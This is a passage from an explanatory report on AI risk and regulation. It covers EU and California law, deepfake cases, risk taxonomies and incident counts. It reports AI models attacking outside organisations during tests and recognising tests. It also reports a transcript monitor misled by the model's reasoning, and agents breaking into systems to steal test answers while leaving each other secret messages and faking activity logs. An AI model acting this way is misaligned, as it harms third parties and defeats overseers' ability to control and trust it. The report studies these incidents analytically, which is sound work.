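
Retraining may have worked, since the newer Claude models attack much less. Anthropic also found that adding alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. But the newer models are better at recognising alignment tests. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was being tested in only 2% of AISI's simulated exercises, and its successors did so far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test.

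Some safeguards against malicious users would also have helped in the tests. Anthropic found that the hacking filters on Claude Fable 5, the generally available version of Mythos 5, would have blocked all three incidents it studied closely. A filter that detects attacks can block them whether a person or the model had the idea. Testers switch such filters off because they would hide the ability being measured, so in a test the network has to provide the protection. iTnews reports that Anthropic also supplied Mythos 5 without the filters to invited organisations doing defensive security work.

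Monitoring that relies on the model's written reasoning worked less well. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads transcripts after the fact, would have missed the PyPI attack because Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour.

Cutting off the network would have prevented Anthropic's test incidents but would not have helped against the spies, since paying customers need Claude to reach real systems. A model that looked harder for evidence of permission might have helped in both cases. The spies falsely told Claude that they were testing a client's defences, and Anthropic's testers mistakenly told it that it was in a sealed simulation. Both times, Claude attacked organisations that had never agreed to it. Opus 4.7's response to added clues about authorisation suggests that developers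 could train models to look for such evidence. This training would work better against honest errors than against spies, who can forge a client's permission.

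## What European and American law requires for each risk

After the break-ins, the companies mostly decided for themselves what to disclose and fix. Lawmakers can make such steps compulsory, but they first have to decide whom to regulate. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argued that rules aimed at known users and industries come too late for the most capable models, mainly because a dangerous ability can arise during development or after release without anyone predicting or noticing it. The paper calls this the unexpected capabilities problem. Rules for hospitals and power stations will miss an ability that first appears in a general chatbot, where criminals can use it too.

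A developer may not know everything it has to guard against, and users keep finding ways around a released model's safeguards. Models also spread quickly. Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and within a week people had posted them on several websites. A developer may therefore lose control of a model before anyone discovers what it can do.

Anderljung and colleagues wanted governments to set safety standards, require developers to share information with regulators, and enforce the standards, possibly through licences. Developers would test models for dangerous abilities before release and run a lighter assessment about every three months afterwards. They would also keep the ability to withdraw a model quickly, which might mean not publishing its weights until doing so seemed safe.

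Anderljung and colleagues define a frontier model as a highly capable one that could have dangerous abilities. They admit that this definition is too imprecise for a law, since a regulator would have to judge what a model might do before knowing whether the rules applied. Legislators have mostly used computing power instead, because a developer can calculate it before training starts. Computing power is a rough substitute, since better data and algorithms can give a smaller model the same abilities.

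Others worry about the burden on open development. Published weights let outside researchers study a model and small companies build on it, but a licensing system could limit development to a few large firms. Anderljung and colleagues list this among their concerns, along with the risk that industry would shape the rules in its own favor. Three of their paper's six lead authors worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, accepts the three problems but notes that some researchers think the risks are overblown or still low.

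### Europe's duties for the most capable models

The European Union's AI Act regulates some uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and separately regulates general-purpose models regardless of how people use them. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold, and a developer can argue that its model should not be classified this way.

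The EU AI Act requires the developer of a model that poses systemic risk to evaluate it, including by attacking it as an adversary would. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. Open-weight models are exempt from some of the Act's documentation requirements unless they pose systemic risk.

The voluntary Code of Practice spells out how a developer can meet these duties. It names four risks that every signatory must assess:

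- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over a model
- cyber offence, meaning help with attacks on computer systems
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do.

Signatories also have to look for other risks to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Their tests have to include open-ended ones meant to find unexpected behaviour. This requirement comes closer than any other in either legal system to addressing the problem of unexpected capabilities. Developers have to search for them but may still miss some, for the reasons that GPT-3 and its successors illustrated.

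These duties have applied since August 2025, but Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone over them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, get access to a model to test it, and order a developer to reduce a risk. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Office can also have a model taken off the market, as 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

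The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their additional duties. Mätzler's firm represents such developers and found the office very cooperative before the August deadline.

### Labels and platforms

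A fake-news campaign is more likely to fall under two other sets of European rules, which apply regardless of how capable the model is. One set requires AI-generated content to be labeled. A company that offers a generator of text, images, audio or video must put a machine-readable mark in the output. Someone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake, a realistic fake of a real person or event, must disclose that it is artificial. The same applies to AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest.

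The exceptions matter for propaganda. Text needs no disclosure if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for publishing it, and a tool that only helps with standard editing doesn't have to mark its output. The articles by the invented Iranian journalists would probably have qualified for both exceptions, since the operators used ChatGPT to polish them and real editors published them. Propagandists are also unlikely to label fakes voluntarily, so the machine-readable mark is more useful than disclosure, as long as it survives copying and editing.

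The other set is the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms and search engines. Those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce the risks their services pose to elections and public debate, and the Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The Act does not make false statements illegal, but it applies to networks of fake accounts whether people or models wrote the posts. This makes it useful against influence operations, whose main difficulty is reaching an audience. In December 2024 the Commission opened an investigation into whether TikTok had done enough to limit risks to Romania's presidential election.

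Some of the AI Act's deadlines moved in 2026. Older generators got four more months to start marking their output, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). CADE's *EU begins enforcing AI Act transparency rules* gives the later deadlines for other duties.

| Duty | Who has it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assess and reduce systemic risk, report serious incidents | Developers of the most capable models | In force; models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 |
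| Mark output so that software can recognise it | Companies that offer generators | In force since 2 August, and since 2 December for older systems |
| Disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text | People and organisations using AI professionally | In force since 2 August |
| Reduce risks to elections | Very large platforms and search engines | In force since 2023 |
| Meet safety rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring | Developers and users of those systems | Not in force until December 2027 or August 2028 |

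The labelling rules may lack an enforcer in some member states. National authorities supervise most of these rules, but by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be the contact point, according to 高.

### What counts as a catastrophe in California

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, so the nearest equivalent to Europe's rules for capable models is a California law, SB 53, from September 2025. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore face the stricter duties in Europe but would not be covered by SB 53.

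A developer with revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It must also publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a new model, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The law bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report dangers.

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a "catastrophic risk" as one in which a single incident threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Murder, assault,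 extortion and theft count as serious crimes.

An ordinary disinformation campaign can't meet this definition. Swinging an election injures nobody and destroys no property. A false report that a company is bankrupt might cut its market value by $5 billion, but a fall in the value of equity isn't damage under the law. False medical advice could hurt more than 50 people, which satisfies the first part, but a propagandist who directs the campaign is supervising the model, and no weapon is involved.

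Fraud by an unsupervised agent is probably the deception that comes closest to qualifying. Theft by false pretences is on the list, so an agent that took more than $1 billion from the public through an invented investment scheme might qualify if a court treated all the thefts as one incident. It would qualify because of the stolen money, so the same agent could spread political lies to millions of people without coming under the law.

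The condition about human oversight also has an odd effect on which hacking the law covers. The spies who used Claude in 2025 made only a handful of important decisions in each campaign. If a court considered that meaningful supervision, their attack would fall outside the definition however much damage it did, although an agent that did the same damage on its own would be covered. This is because the law covers help for a malicious person only when the help concerns weapons.

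SB 53 covers only "foreseeable" risks, but these can include latent capabilities. A developer can foresee that a model might help with weapons without knowing that it can, and the law requires frameworks to explain how the company assesses such abilities. A kind of danger that nobody had imagined is harder to count as foreseeable. The law also excludes information that is already public in a substantially similar form, which is a simple version of the marginal-risk test.

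### A break-in that nobody had to report

California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. In July 2026 the AI platform Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that agents built on two of its models had broken in during an internal hacking test, apparently to steal the test's answers. California did not require OpenAI to report the break-in.

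Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain why in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth requires the model to deceive its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have met the conditions about deception and testing, but found the condition about catastrophic risk the hardest to meet, since the break-in injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

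A state official told a hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Later that month, outside investigators reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. These findings considerably strengthen the case for deception, but they don't show whether the risk of catastrophe had increased. The official's office has since said that the law was never intended to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

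Legislators chose this narrow scope. According to a California Assembly analysis, amendments limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm, and merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk". Laws in New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words, so they have the same gap.

Arnold and Llerena want companies to report anything likely to change the government's understanding of the risks, including unexpected results, advanced abilities in biology or hacking, and security failures. They point out that nobody can tell whether a model deceived its developer without investigating, so a law that requires proof of deception before a company must report gets the order wrong. The criticism is convincing and especially relevant to latent capabilities, where a report is most useful before anyone is hurt. Requiring more reports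 could, however, discourage companies from looking for problems. To counter this, they suggest minimum standards for risk assessments and anonymous, combined reports.

In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill than the state's current law, SB 53. It would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut a model down. Eight members of Congress had urged the veto, calling the bill's concerns "hypothetical". Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and now wants California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, treat SB 53 as a first step meant to produce evidence for later laws, and say the state will need to make sure it gets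 enough information about serious incidents.

European officials were no better informed. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post. The Act defines a serious incident mostly by harm that has already happened. Its duties apply to models on the European market, so it is less clear how far they cover a model that a company is still testing.

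### Election deepfakes and free speech

California also tried to regulate political fakes. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes satirical videos, posted a mock campaign advertisement with an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice. Governor Newsom said such videos should be illegal, and in September he signed two bills about them. One of them, AB 2839, banned people from maliciously distributing materially deceptive content about candidates in the 120 days before an election, and let anyone who received it sue. The law allowed satire only with a label as large as the biggest text in the video, and on Kohls's video that label would have filled the screen.

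Kohls sued, and in October 2024 a federal judge, John Mendez, blocked most of California's AB 2839. In August 2025 he struck it down. He decided the case, *Kohls v. Bonta*, under the First Amendment, which protects much false speech. When a law restricts speech because of its content, the state has to show that the law serves a compelling interest and that nothing less restrictive would work. Mendez accepted that deepfakes could endanger elections, but called AB 2839 "a hammer instead of a scalpel". He found that it restricted speech that caused no legally recognised harm, and that California could have relied on existing law and on people answering false videos with true ones.

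That last argument is weaker against a video like the one about James Talarico, which had spread widely before rebuttals appeared. But a ban that lets any offended viewer sue would also threaten a lot of political comedy, which was the judge's main concern.

The second law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content. Mendez found that it conflicted with Section 230, a federal statute that shields platforms from most liability for what their users post. A platform duty like Europe's would therefore face both constitutional and statutory obstacles in the United States.

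More than twenty other states have laws on political deepfakes, and the California rulings do not bind courts in those states. In 2019, Texas made it a crime to create a deepfake video intended to injure a candidate and publish it within 30 days of an election. The Talarico video appeared two weeks before the vote, so its makers may well have broken that law, but to try them, Texas prosecutors would have to find them and bring them from Russia.

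SB 53 is less exposed to this kind of challenge because it regulates how companies manage dangerous models rather than what citizens may publish. It isn't immune, though. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of another California law that made social media companies report how they handled content such as disinformation, reasoning that the state was forcing them to speak about controversial matters.

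European law allows label requirements more readily than American law does. The AI Act also requires disclosure on satirical deepfakes, but only in a way that doesn't spoil the work, which avoids a label that fills the screen.

### One campaign and one late discovery

In one hypothetical case, a political consultant uses a chatbot and a video generator to create a false story that a candidate took bribes, and posts it on a large social network a week before an election. In a second, a model has been on sale for six months when university researchers find a prompt that makes it guide a novice through producing a nerve agent. Nobody has been hurt, and the developer had tested for this ability and found nothing.

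| | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| **Campaign:** who is liable | The consultant, for the undisclosed deepfake; the platform or developer, only for neglecting its own duties | The consultant, if the candidate can prove defamation |
| **Campaign:** who must report | Usually nobody, though large platforms publish yearly risk assessments | Nobody |
| **Campaign:** what an authority can order | Changes to the platform or model, and fines | Damages, after a lawsuit |
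| **Late discovery:** who is liable | The developer, if its testing or response was inadequate | The developer, if it broke its own framework or misled the public |
| **Late discovery:** who must report | The developer, by updating its risk report for the AI Office | Nobody, unless a critical safety incident follows |
| **Late discovery:** what an authority can order | Safeguards, restrictions, withdrawal and fines | Up to $1 million per violation |

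In the campaign, the consultant intended the harm, and both systems hold the consultant responsible first. They differ mainly in what happens to the companies. The Commission can ask the developer whether it assessed harmful manipulation and ask the platform what it did to protect the election. It can't fine either company merely because a false story got through. In California, the candidate has to sue the consultant and, as a public figure, prove that the consultant knew the story was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. The candidate should be able to prove this when the consultant invented the story, but the judgment will come long after the vote.

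A developer that tested its model properly but missed an ability discovered later has probably broken no law in Europe or the United States, so its legal position depends on what it does after the discovery. In Europe, the Code calls for the developer to revise its risk report when new evidence undermines the case that the model is acceptably safe. The AI Office can also test the model itself and have it withdrawn if the results are unsatisfactory. If someone is later hurt, the Code's deadline for a first incident report is between two and 15 days, depending on the harm.

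California's SB 53 relies on the framework that the developer wrote. If the developer promised there to do a new assessment when someone finds a better way to elicit an ability, breaking that promise is a violation, and the Attorney General can sue. Without such a promise, SB 53 may not require any action. The law also provides no power to order a recall. A dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex shows how hard such promises can be to enforce. As Nolan (2026) reports, a watchdog group alleged in February that releasing the model had violated SB 53. OpenAI denied it and said the relevant language in its framework was ambiguous.

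Victims can also sue for compensation. In Europe, a revised product liability directive that explicitly covers software will apply to products sold after 9 December 2026. An injured person will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. In most member states, however, the developer can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A case about a latent capability could therefore depend on whether the best available testing would have found it, and not having looked would not be a defence.

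## How published taxonomies divide the risks

Lawmakers mostly list the harms they want to prevent, while researchers have more often tried to sort AI risks by their causes. An MIT-led team found 74 documents that do this in some form, which together name 1,725 risks. Five well-known schemes use different features to sort the risks, so they classify several of the earlier cases differently.

### What each scheme sorts by

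By early 2019 many people divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), published three days before OpenAI announced GPT-2, describes misuse as people using AI unethically, most clearly out of malice. In an accident, a system behaves in an unintended way, such as when a self-driving car misreads the road and crashes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe found this division useful but thought it focused attention on the last step before the harm, so they added a perspective they called structure to examine the incentives behind people's choices.

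Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, sort 21 risks into six areas and trace the origin of each. Misinformation harms include false text that a model produces because its training does not reliably teach it to separate true statements from false ones. Malicious uses cover people who try to cause harm with a model. A chatbot's invented safe dose of a medicine therefore falls under the first area and a troll farm's invented story under the second, even if both are equally false. Weidinger and colleagues warn that the origin of a risk is an imperfect guide to the remedy. For example, a model can leak private data because its training text contained that data, but a developer can reduce the leaks by changing the training method or restricting access, as well as by cleaning the text.

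*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), from a team at MIT, classifies each risk by three features instead of putting it in a single category: entity (whether a human or an AI system causes the risk), intent (whether the harm is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal) and timing (before or after deployment). Each feature also has an "other" option for unclear or mixed cases. Of the risks the team could code, it attributed 42% to AI and 38% to humans, and 35% each to intentional and unintentional causes. These percentages reflect which risks people writing about AI have chosen to list, not how often harms occur.

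Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind classify risks by who the adversary is, if there is one. In misuse it is the user, and in misalignment it is the AI system. Mistakes have no adversary, because the system causes harm without realising it. Structural risks come from the interaction of many people, organisations or systems. The grouping is meant to match defences to threats, much as a bank uses locks against robbers and audits against dishonest cashiers who already have the keys.

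The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has the closest thing to an official taxonomy, since its advisory panel includes nominees from more than 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. It divides the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions range from fabricated facts to humans losing control of AI, and systemic risks include job losses and overreliance on chatbots. The report uses "systemic" for harm that comes from widespread use across society, whereas the EU's AI Act uses it for large-scale harm from the most capable models. A model that could help a terrorist build a weapon would therefore pose a systemic risk under the Act but a malicious-use risk in the report.

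A newer scheme, in the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, sorts risks by impact. One of its five areas covers misuse and crime, but another, catastrophic risks, covers both the spread of dangerous capabilities and loss of control. A terrorist's use of a dangerous model could therefore fall in the same area as a model that nobody controls, whereas DeepMind's scheme separates the two.

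### Harm without a single culprit

In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, although commentators had first blamed its vision system. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit. Other engineers under the same pressure might well have made the same choice. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such cases to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what triggered the slide.

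AI can also change the incentives. If it became good enough at tracking missiles and submarines that a country feared losing its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, that country would have more reason to strike first in a crisis. AI would then have raised the risk of war even if it worked as designed, nobody misused it and it took no part in the fighting.

It is less clear whether structure is a kind of risk or a way of looking at every risk. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post co-written by the policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, argues that it is mainly a way of looking. The post gives the example of researchers who publish language models to build their reputations, and propagandists who then use the models to spread falsehoods. This misuse has a structural cause, the researchers' incentive to publish, and Google's commercial interest in helping students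 copy GPT-2 was a similar incentive. If every risk can have structural causes, it makes little sense to ask what percentage of AI risk is structural.

Shah and colleagues nevertheless make structural risks a category, which they limit to harms that no change to a single person's behaviour or a single system would have prevented. This excludes the Uber crash, because an engineer could have prevented it by leaving the emergency brake enabled. Yet the crash is one of the main examples in the 2019 article, and Allan Dafoe co-wrote both papers. The narrower definition suits a developer deciding what its own engineers can fix. Shah and colleagues' DeepMind paper leaves structural risks out of its plans because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions, which one company can't easily create.

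### The earlier cases in the five schemes

The table applies each scheme's definitions to the earlier cases. Most of the cases are newer than most of the schemes, so the entries are judgements, and some could reasonably be different.

| Case | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Weidinger and colleagues | Slattery and colleagues | Shah and colleagues | *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
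| Feared fake news from GPT-2; Bogus Bylines; espionage with Claude | Misuse | Malicious uses | Human, intentional, after deployment | Misuse | Malicious use |
| Arithmetic and other abilities found in GPT-3 | None | None | None | None | None |
| Chatbots' answers about James Talarico | Accident | Misinformation harms | Human or AI, intent depends on whose, after deployment | Mistake | Malfunction |
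| GPT-4o's flattery; manipulation by Gemini without instructions to manipulate | Accident | Human-computer interaction harms | AI, intent unclear | Mistake or misalignment | Malicious use |
| Claude's attacks on outsiders during tests | Accident | None | AI, intent unclear, before or after deployment | Misalignment | Malfunction |

The taxonomies classify harm in the same way when a person directs a model to cause it. They differ most on flattery and manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses these in its chapter on malicious use, although it says that AI can manipulate people unintentionally and cites sycophancy as an example. A reader looking for ways to prevent another update that makes a model flatter its users would therefore have to look in the same chapter as propaganda and fraud.

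The Talarico case needs two entries in most of the schemes, because the people who made the video acted maliciously and the chatbots that repeated its claim did not. A scheme that allows only one entry would leave out one of the two. The MIT scheme has an "other" option for entity, which covers harm that arises from interaction between people and AI, as well as risks whose cause was unclear. About a fifth of the risks in the repository fall into that option.

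Whether Claude's attacks during tests count as misalignment depends on whether the model caused harm "knowingly", and the evidence about what Mythos 5 knew was mixed. But Shah and colleagues define knowing very broadly, so that it includes an "instinctive" bias learned in training and harm that the model makes no attempt to hide. The biased reasoning that researchers found in Mythos 5 probably qualifies. Such a broad definition makes the term "adversary" misleading, because a model can meet it through a bad habit without plotting against anyone.

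Weidinger and colleagues included no category for the attacks because they left out risks that depended on abilities they thought were several years away. That limit was reasonable for a paper completed in 2021, but a taxonomy limited in this way can become incomplete simply because models improve.

None of the five schemes has a category for abilities that people don't know about. This is partly because they classify harms, and some of these abilities, such as adding three-digit numbers, are harmless. A dangerous ability is easier to classify, but only after someone has thought of it. For example, all five schemes have a place for the late discovery of a model's skill with nerve agents, under the use that people fear. The MIT repository comes closest to covering the ability itself. Its separate list of 24 types of harm includes "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", which may lead to mass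 harm through malicious people, misaligned systems or plain failure. But this entry doesn't record whether anyone knew about the capability.

### Reasons to separate misuse from latent capability

A person who misuses a model is an adversary who adapts. Banned propagandists, for example, open new accounts. An undiscovered ability involves no such adversary, and looking for it doesn't usually make it harder to find. The exception is when a model hides what it can do, which is also a misalignment problem.

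The two risks also call for different evidence. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe, and Shah and colleagues describe two kinds for misuse. An inability case is an argument that the model can't do the harmful thing. In a red-teamed case, developers accept that it can, and use simulated attacks to argue that the safeguards are strong enough. Because real attackers may try harder than testers, the testers might get full knowledge of the safeguards or face a deliberately weakened version. A latent capability undermines an inability case, because the argument is only as good as the search for abilities. The weak point of a red-teamed case is more likely to be an attack the testers didn't try.

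Different evidence leads to different safeguards. Refusals, account bans and user vetting help keep people from using a dangerous ability, while finding an unknown ability takes broader testing and better elicitation, and either set of measures is a poor substitute for the other.

The two kinds of risk also differ in timing. Outsiders usually can't misuse a model until they have access to it, but a developer can look for hidden abilities and tendencies during training, and some harm occurs at that stage. One of the Claude models that attacked outside companies was an unreleased research model. But only 13% of the risks in the MIT repository arise before deployment, compared with 62% after it. Slattery and colleagues suggest that too much attention to risks after deployment could lead people to overlook threats from development.

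### Reasons to doubt the division

Separating the two risks is harder when misuse depends on an ability that nobody foresaw. A stalker who discovers that a chatbot can work out where holiday photographs were taken is both misusing it and revealing a latent capability. DeepMind adds safeguards against misuse only when its tests find a dangerous ability, so looking for latent capabilities is the first step in preventing misuse. A company that gave the two jobs to teams that rarely spoke might guard only against misuse of the abilities it had already listed.

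The defences also overlap. DeepMind's plan relies on monitoring and access restrictions against both malicious users and misaligned models, and Anthropic's hacking filters would have worked against Claude as well as against hackers.

Shah and colleagues say that their four areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". Their example is a misaligned model that gets a malicious person to help it copy its own weights out of the company. They advise applying the safeguards for both areas, but leave open whether some combinations need safeguards of their own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a similar warning about its three categories. Neither source supports treating its categories as strictly separate, so much of the case against separation is an objection to using the categories more rigidly than these sources do.

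More seriously, categories influence whom people blame. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that looking for misuse or accidents leads policymakers to punish a culprit or fix a component, when they could have intervened much earlier. Incident data has the same problem. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analysed 1,331 reported incidents involving children and recorded one main failure for each. The study acknowledges that this identifies the failure closest to the harm, not the whole chain of events. In the Talarico case, the recorded failure would be a chatbot's answer, although the chain began with a forged accusation.

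### Krueger's objection and the replies

The best-known criticism of the older terms, "accident" and "misuse", concerns existential risk, or "x-risk", the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2023) argues that neither word describes the most likely route to such a catastrophe. He expects companies to deploy dangerous systems negligently, because they gain the benefits while everyone shares the risk, as with climate change. He thinks "accident" excuses people who should have known better, while "misuse" wrongly suggests that someone wanted to destroy the world, which almost nobody does. He mainly objects to presenting the two words as the only options.

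Rohin Shah, who later led DeepMind's paper, replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes "accidents" and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" sounded more like an excuse, since it implies that no particular person or organisation was at fault. Krueger agreed that this was a good point, but worried that people who blame careless developers will conclude that developers just need to take more care, and will overlook the incentives that make them careless.

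Others defended the distinction because it helps people communicate. Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, said that newcomers tend to assume any warning about AI catastrophe is about bad people using AI, even after he has repeatedly told them otherwise. He therefore wanted a term for a catastrophe that the people who switched on the system did not want. Another commenter suggested "recklessness", but Rob Bensinger pointed out that researchers who don't feel reckless at work may decide that the warning isn't about them.

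The commenter zeshen compared AI to guns. Better safety protocols can prevent someone from mistaking a real gun for a stage prop, laws and security can prevent school shootings, and diplomacy can prevent wars. Zeshen argued that these categories are useful because they lead to different remedies, even though each kind of gun death has complicated causes. Krueger replied that the distinction might help in some very limited contexts, but that AI is not much like guns.

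Byrnes agreed that "accident or misuse" is a poor way to divide existential risks. He imagined two countries that each tell an AI system to win a war, and the systems then kill everyone in the crossfire. Both systems do roughly what their owners asked, and neither owner is necessarily a villain.

Part of this dispute is only about what "accident" means, and the DeepMind scheme avoids that part by using "misalignment" and "mistakes" instead. Krueger's point about negligence is harder to answer. DeepMind's areas describe the intentions of the user and the model, but not those of a company that notices a warning sign and releases the model anyway. OpenAI did this with its flattering update, and calling the flattery a mistake or misalignment doesn't describe the company's decision.

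### Recording intent and knowledge separately

An alternative to assigning each risk to a category is to record what each person or organisation involved intended and knew. The *Clarifications* post was followed by a comment in which its author moved in this direction. The author had come to find it confusing to sort risks by whether they were "mostly" due to malice, incompetence or incentives, because nobody could say what "mostly" meant, and thought it was enough to remember that all three can contribute.

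Another comment on the post borrows a scale from law that combines intent with foreknowledge. It can be illustrated with invented cases about a model that can locate photographs:

| Level | What the person wanted or knew | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Wanted the harm | A stalker uses the model to find a victim. |
| Oblique intent | Knew the harm would follow, as a side effect | A company sells the service to customers it knows are stalkers, for the money. |
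| Recklessness | Knew there was a chance of harm | A developer measures the ability and releases the model without safeguards. |
| Negligence | Should have known | A developer never runs the test, although others have published it. |
| Accident | Could not have been expected to know | A developer releases the model before anyone has thought of such a test. |

The scale covers the middle ground that Krueger found missing between accidents and deliberate harm, but it works only if each person is rated separately. When a stalker uses a model ability that nobody had discovered before, the stalker is at the top of the scale and the developer is at the bottom, so a single rating for the incident would be wrong about one of them.

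The MIT scheme's intent field is less precise, because it counts a harm as intentional if it was an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. A company that releases a chatbot knowing that it will sometimes invent laws expects some harm but doesn't want it. Two careful people could code that case differently, and a reader who treats "intentional" as a synonym for misuse would overestimate misuse. Recording separately whether someone wanted the harm and whether they knew about it would remove the ambiguity. It would also help to record when the developer first knew, because a harm that is unexpected at first may be well known a few months later.

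In the discussion of his post, Krueger describes intentions as incomplete specifications. A campaigner might, for example, want a persuasive chatbot but not foresee its false claims. A record could note both details, which a choice between misuse and accident would leave out.

The main difficulty is finding out what a developer knew. Test results and internal warnings are often private, and a company that expects lawsuits has a reason to keep them that way. A database compiled from news reports would have to leave the field for developer knowledge blank for many incidents. A blank would be better than a guess, and over time the blanks might show where regulators should demand information.

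### Counting incidents by intent

The AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn largely from news reports, applies the MIT scheme to 988 incidents. It classifies 560 as unintentional, 416 as intentional and 12 as other. It attributes 699 mainly to AI, 281 to humans and 8 to other causes. Since the human and other groups total 289, at least 127 of the intentional incidents must be among those attributed to AI. "Intentional" in this data therefore can't simply mean that a person misused a model.

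The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies entries from the same database, puts the intentional share higher, at 51%. Newer entries may explain the difference. The database's numbering had reached 1,470 by the end of April 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*), so the 988 incidents are about two-thirds of the total. The Repository reports that the intentional share rose every year from 2021 to 2025. Malicious actors accounted for 35% of all incidents in the tracker but 57% of those from 2025, and most of their incidents involved fraud, scams or targeted manipulation.

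These figures cover all kinds of AI. Systems that generate images, voices or video account for around half of the reported incidents, so a rise in celebrity deepfakes could increase the intentional share even if nothing changed for language models.

Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) got a very different result in *RealHarm*, a study limited to text chatbots. They reviewed more than 700 incidents from the AI Incident Database and other sources, and attributed 76% of the failures they analysed to flaws in the model, 9% to technical flaws and only 15% to intentional abuse. But they included a case only if much of the conversation was public and the case could harm the company that deployed the chatbot. Spies and propagandists rarely publish their conversations, and a false newspaper article written with a chatbot may not harm the chatbot's owner. The 15% figure is useful to a business worried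 about its customer-service bot, but it doesn't contradict the tracker's 51%, which measures something else.

The classifications are somewhat uncertain. Language models produce them, and the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared eight models with two human experts on ten incidents. The experts disagreed on some classifications before discussing them. On cause and intent, all eight models matched the experts' agreed answers more often than the experts had initially matched each other. This is encouraging, but ten incidents are too few to establish how reliable the models are. The tracker also assigns each incident only one category per scheme, which hides mixed causes like those that make the Talarico case difficult to classify.

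A bigger problem is which events get reported. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that a raw count mixes three things, which can be written as

reported incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms reported.

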